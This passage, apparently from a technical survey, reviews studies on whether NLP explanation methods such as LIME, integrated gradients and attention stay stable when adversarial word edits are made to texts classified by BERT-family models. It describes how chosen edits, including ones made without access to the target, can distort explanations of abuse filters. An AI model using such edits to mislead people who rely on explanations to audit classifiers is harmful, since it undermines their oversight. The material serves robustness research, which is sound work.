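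The third classifier was a BERT model trained to keep its predictions when someone edits the text. Its explanations were less stable than those of the other two. On news articles with less than 10% of the words replaced, the correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.81 for DistilBERT and 0.73 for RoBERTa. Training a model to keep its predictions evidently does not guarantee stable explanations, but without results for an ordinary BERT model, it is unclear whether the training made them less stable.

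Sinha and colleagues also tested LIME, but their results are a poor basis for comparing it with integrated gradients. They gave LIME only 500 altered copies, which Burger and colleagues argue greatly exaggerates its instability. Sinha and colleagues also report identical LIME results for two different measures on the film-review sentences, so at least one set must be wrong.

In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) compared four kinds of edit on 872 film-review sentences. The explanation method was again integrated gradients, applied to RoBERTa, though they call it a saliency map, a general term for highlighting important parts of an input. An edit succeeded if the prediction stayed the same and the similarity of the word scores fell below a set threshold.

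| Kind of edit | Average words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different form of the same word | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The misspellings and deletions are not directly comparable, because the misspellings altered the highest-scoring words and the deletions removed the lowest-scoring ones. RoBERTa may also not recognise a misspelling such as "astoumding". If it then relied on other words in the sentence, an accurate explanation would have changed too.

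The broadest test is *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022), which covers plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention on six kinds of classifier and five datasets. In every combination, deliberately chosen edits changed the explanations much more than random edits did. For gradients and integrated gradients, no classifier was clearly more robust. Attention weights in transformers were somewhat more stable, but in BERT they were less stable in later layers than in earlier ones. This is a concern for methods that use the last layer's attention, including the trained explainer ExpNet.

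Such results need a close reading because small edits can change what a text means. In one of the paper's examples, a news item about a proposed American air base in Romania, replacing a few words lowered the correlation between the old and new scores to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. But one of the replacements changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", which altered what the item reported.

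Ivankay and colleagues also tested edits made without access to the target system, since someone posting abuse usually sees neither the filter nor its explanations. Edits that worked on one classifier and explanation method also changed the explanations from others. With about a tenth of the words replaced, some of these edits lowered the correlation by about 0.4 more than random edits did, though they were less effective than edits made for the target system. Even a fixed list of replacements, applied without consulting any model, made explanations less similar. The list included subtle changes, such as "good" to "decent", but also some that most readers would notice, such as "movie" to "cinematographic".

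### LIME and gradients under the same rules

Studies use different edits, thresholds and measures, so their results can't show whether LIME is more stable than the perturbation-free methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, tested five methods under the same rules. They took 500 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words from each of two film-review datasets and searched for the most damaging replacements for each method separately. The table gives the Spearman correlations for BERT between the rankings before and after the replacements.

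| Method | Sentences, 1 word replaced | Sentences, 3 words | Reviews, 1 word | Reviews, 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

LIME was the most stable in every column, even though its random sampling adds variation that the gradient methods mostly lack. Its lead over integrated gradients was clear on single sentences but negligible on reviews. The gaps were also smaller on an older recurrent network, where LIME had a correlation of 0.68 and integrated gradients 0.67 with three words of a sentence replaced.

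Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that perturbation-based methods are more stable than gradient-based ones. Their BERT results don't quite support this, because integrated gradients did better than deleting one word at a time in all four columns. Averaging may better explain the methods' ranking, since LIME and integrated gradients combine results from many inputs, while gradient times input uses only one.

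Greater stability does not make LIME more faithful. A method that ranked the words by their position in the sentence would get a perfect correlation after every replacement but reveal nothing about the classifier. The replacements also came from a dictionary that groups words by shared components of meaning, in which "poet" can replace "writer", so some of the changes in the explanations may reflect real changes in meaning.

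### Why repeatable scores can still be sensitive to edits

LIME's explanation can change after an edit because LIME generates new randomly altered copies of the text, and because the text itself has changed. A method without random sampling removes only the first cause. It always gives the same scores for the same text, but it doesn't guarantee similar scores for an edited one.

A small function shows how large the jump can be. Suppose a classifier adds up the strength of the praise in a review and stops at 1, so that $F=\min(1,a+b)$. The review contains "excellent", with a strength of 0.9, and "fine", with 0.2, so $F$ is 1. An editor replaces "fine" with "decent", which has a strength of 0.05, and $F$ falls only to 0.95. With zero as the baseline, the scores are:

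| Method | "excellent" before | "fine" before | "excellent" after | "decent" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Shapley values | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

These calculations are all deterministic. The gradient times input score jumps because the edit moved the sum from the flat part of the function to the sloping part. The other two methods' scores also depend on the function's behaviour further away, so they change much less.

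None of these studies tested a trained explainer, and the papers on PFLex and PLEX don't report testing them against small edits. Trained explainers give repeatable scores, but that isn't evidence that they resist edits. PLEX scores word vectors that depend on the whole text, so replacing one word can change the scores of all the others, although training might reduce this effect.

An edit could also change the scores from an explainer that is separate from the classifier, such as the one by Yang, Yin and colleagues, even if the classifier processed both versions of the text in almost the same way. Inserted words also changed what rationale models selected in the tests described earlier. LINEX aims for consistent scores across similar texts, which is easier than resisting an edit chosen to defeat it.

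### When the explanation should change

Ivankay and colleagues treat a large change in the explanation as a sign that it is unfaithful. They rely on an assumption described by Jacovi and Goldberg, that when a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, it does so for similar reasons. If this holds, a faithful explanation should not change much between such inputs.

After a small edit, a classifier can reach the same category for a different reason. Suppose a filter flags a post mainly because of one insult, and the author replaces the insult with a synonym that the filter doesn't recognize. The filter still flags the post, but now mainly because of a threat in the next sentence. A faithful explanation should now give the highest score to the threat, and one that stayed the same would be wrong.

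Sinha and colleagues turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick" in three steps. DistilBERT rated every version negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.97, then to 0.86 and 0.57. By the last step the classifier was close to changing its prediction, so it was reasonable for the explanation to change too. The first step, from "tedious" to "exasperating", is harder to judge. The explanation shifted considerably while the confidence hardly moved, but the edit had replaced the word that most obviously supported the prediction.

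Unchanged confidence doesn't settle the question, since the filter could assign the same confidence to the threat as to the insult. Someone who has both versions can check by deleting or replacing the disputed words in each and running the classifier again. In the medical example, if removing "joint pain" affected the prediction equally before and after the edit, LIME should not have moved "joint" to eleventh place. This check takes only a few runs of the classifier, but it does perturb the input.
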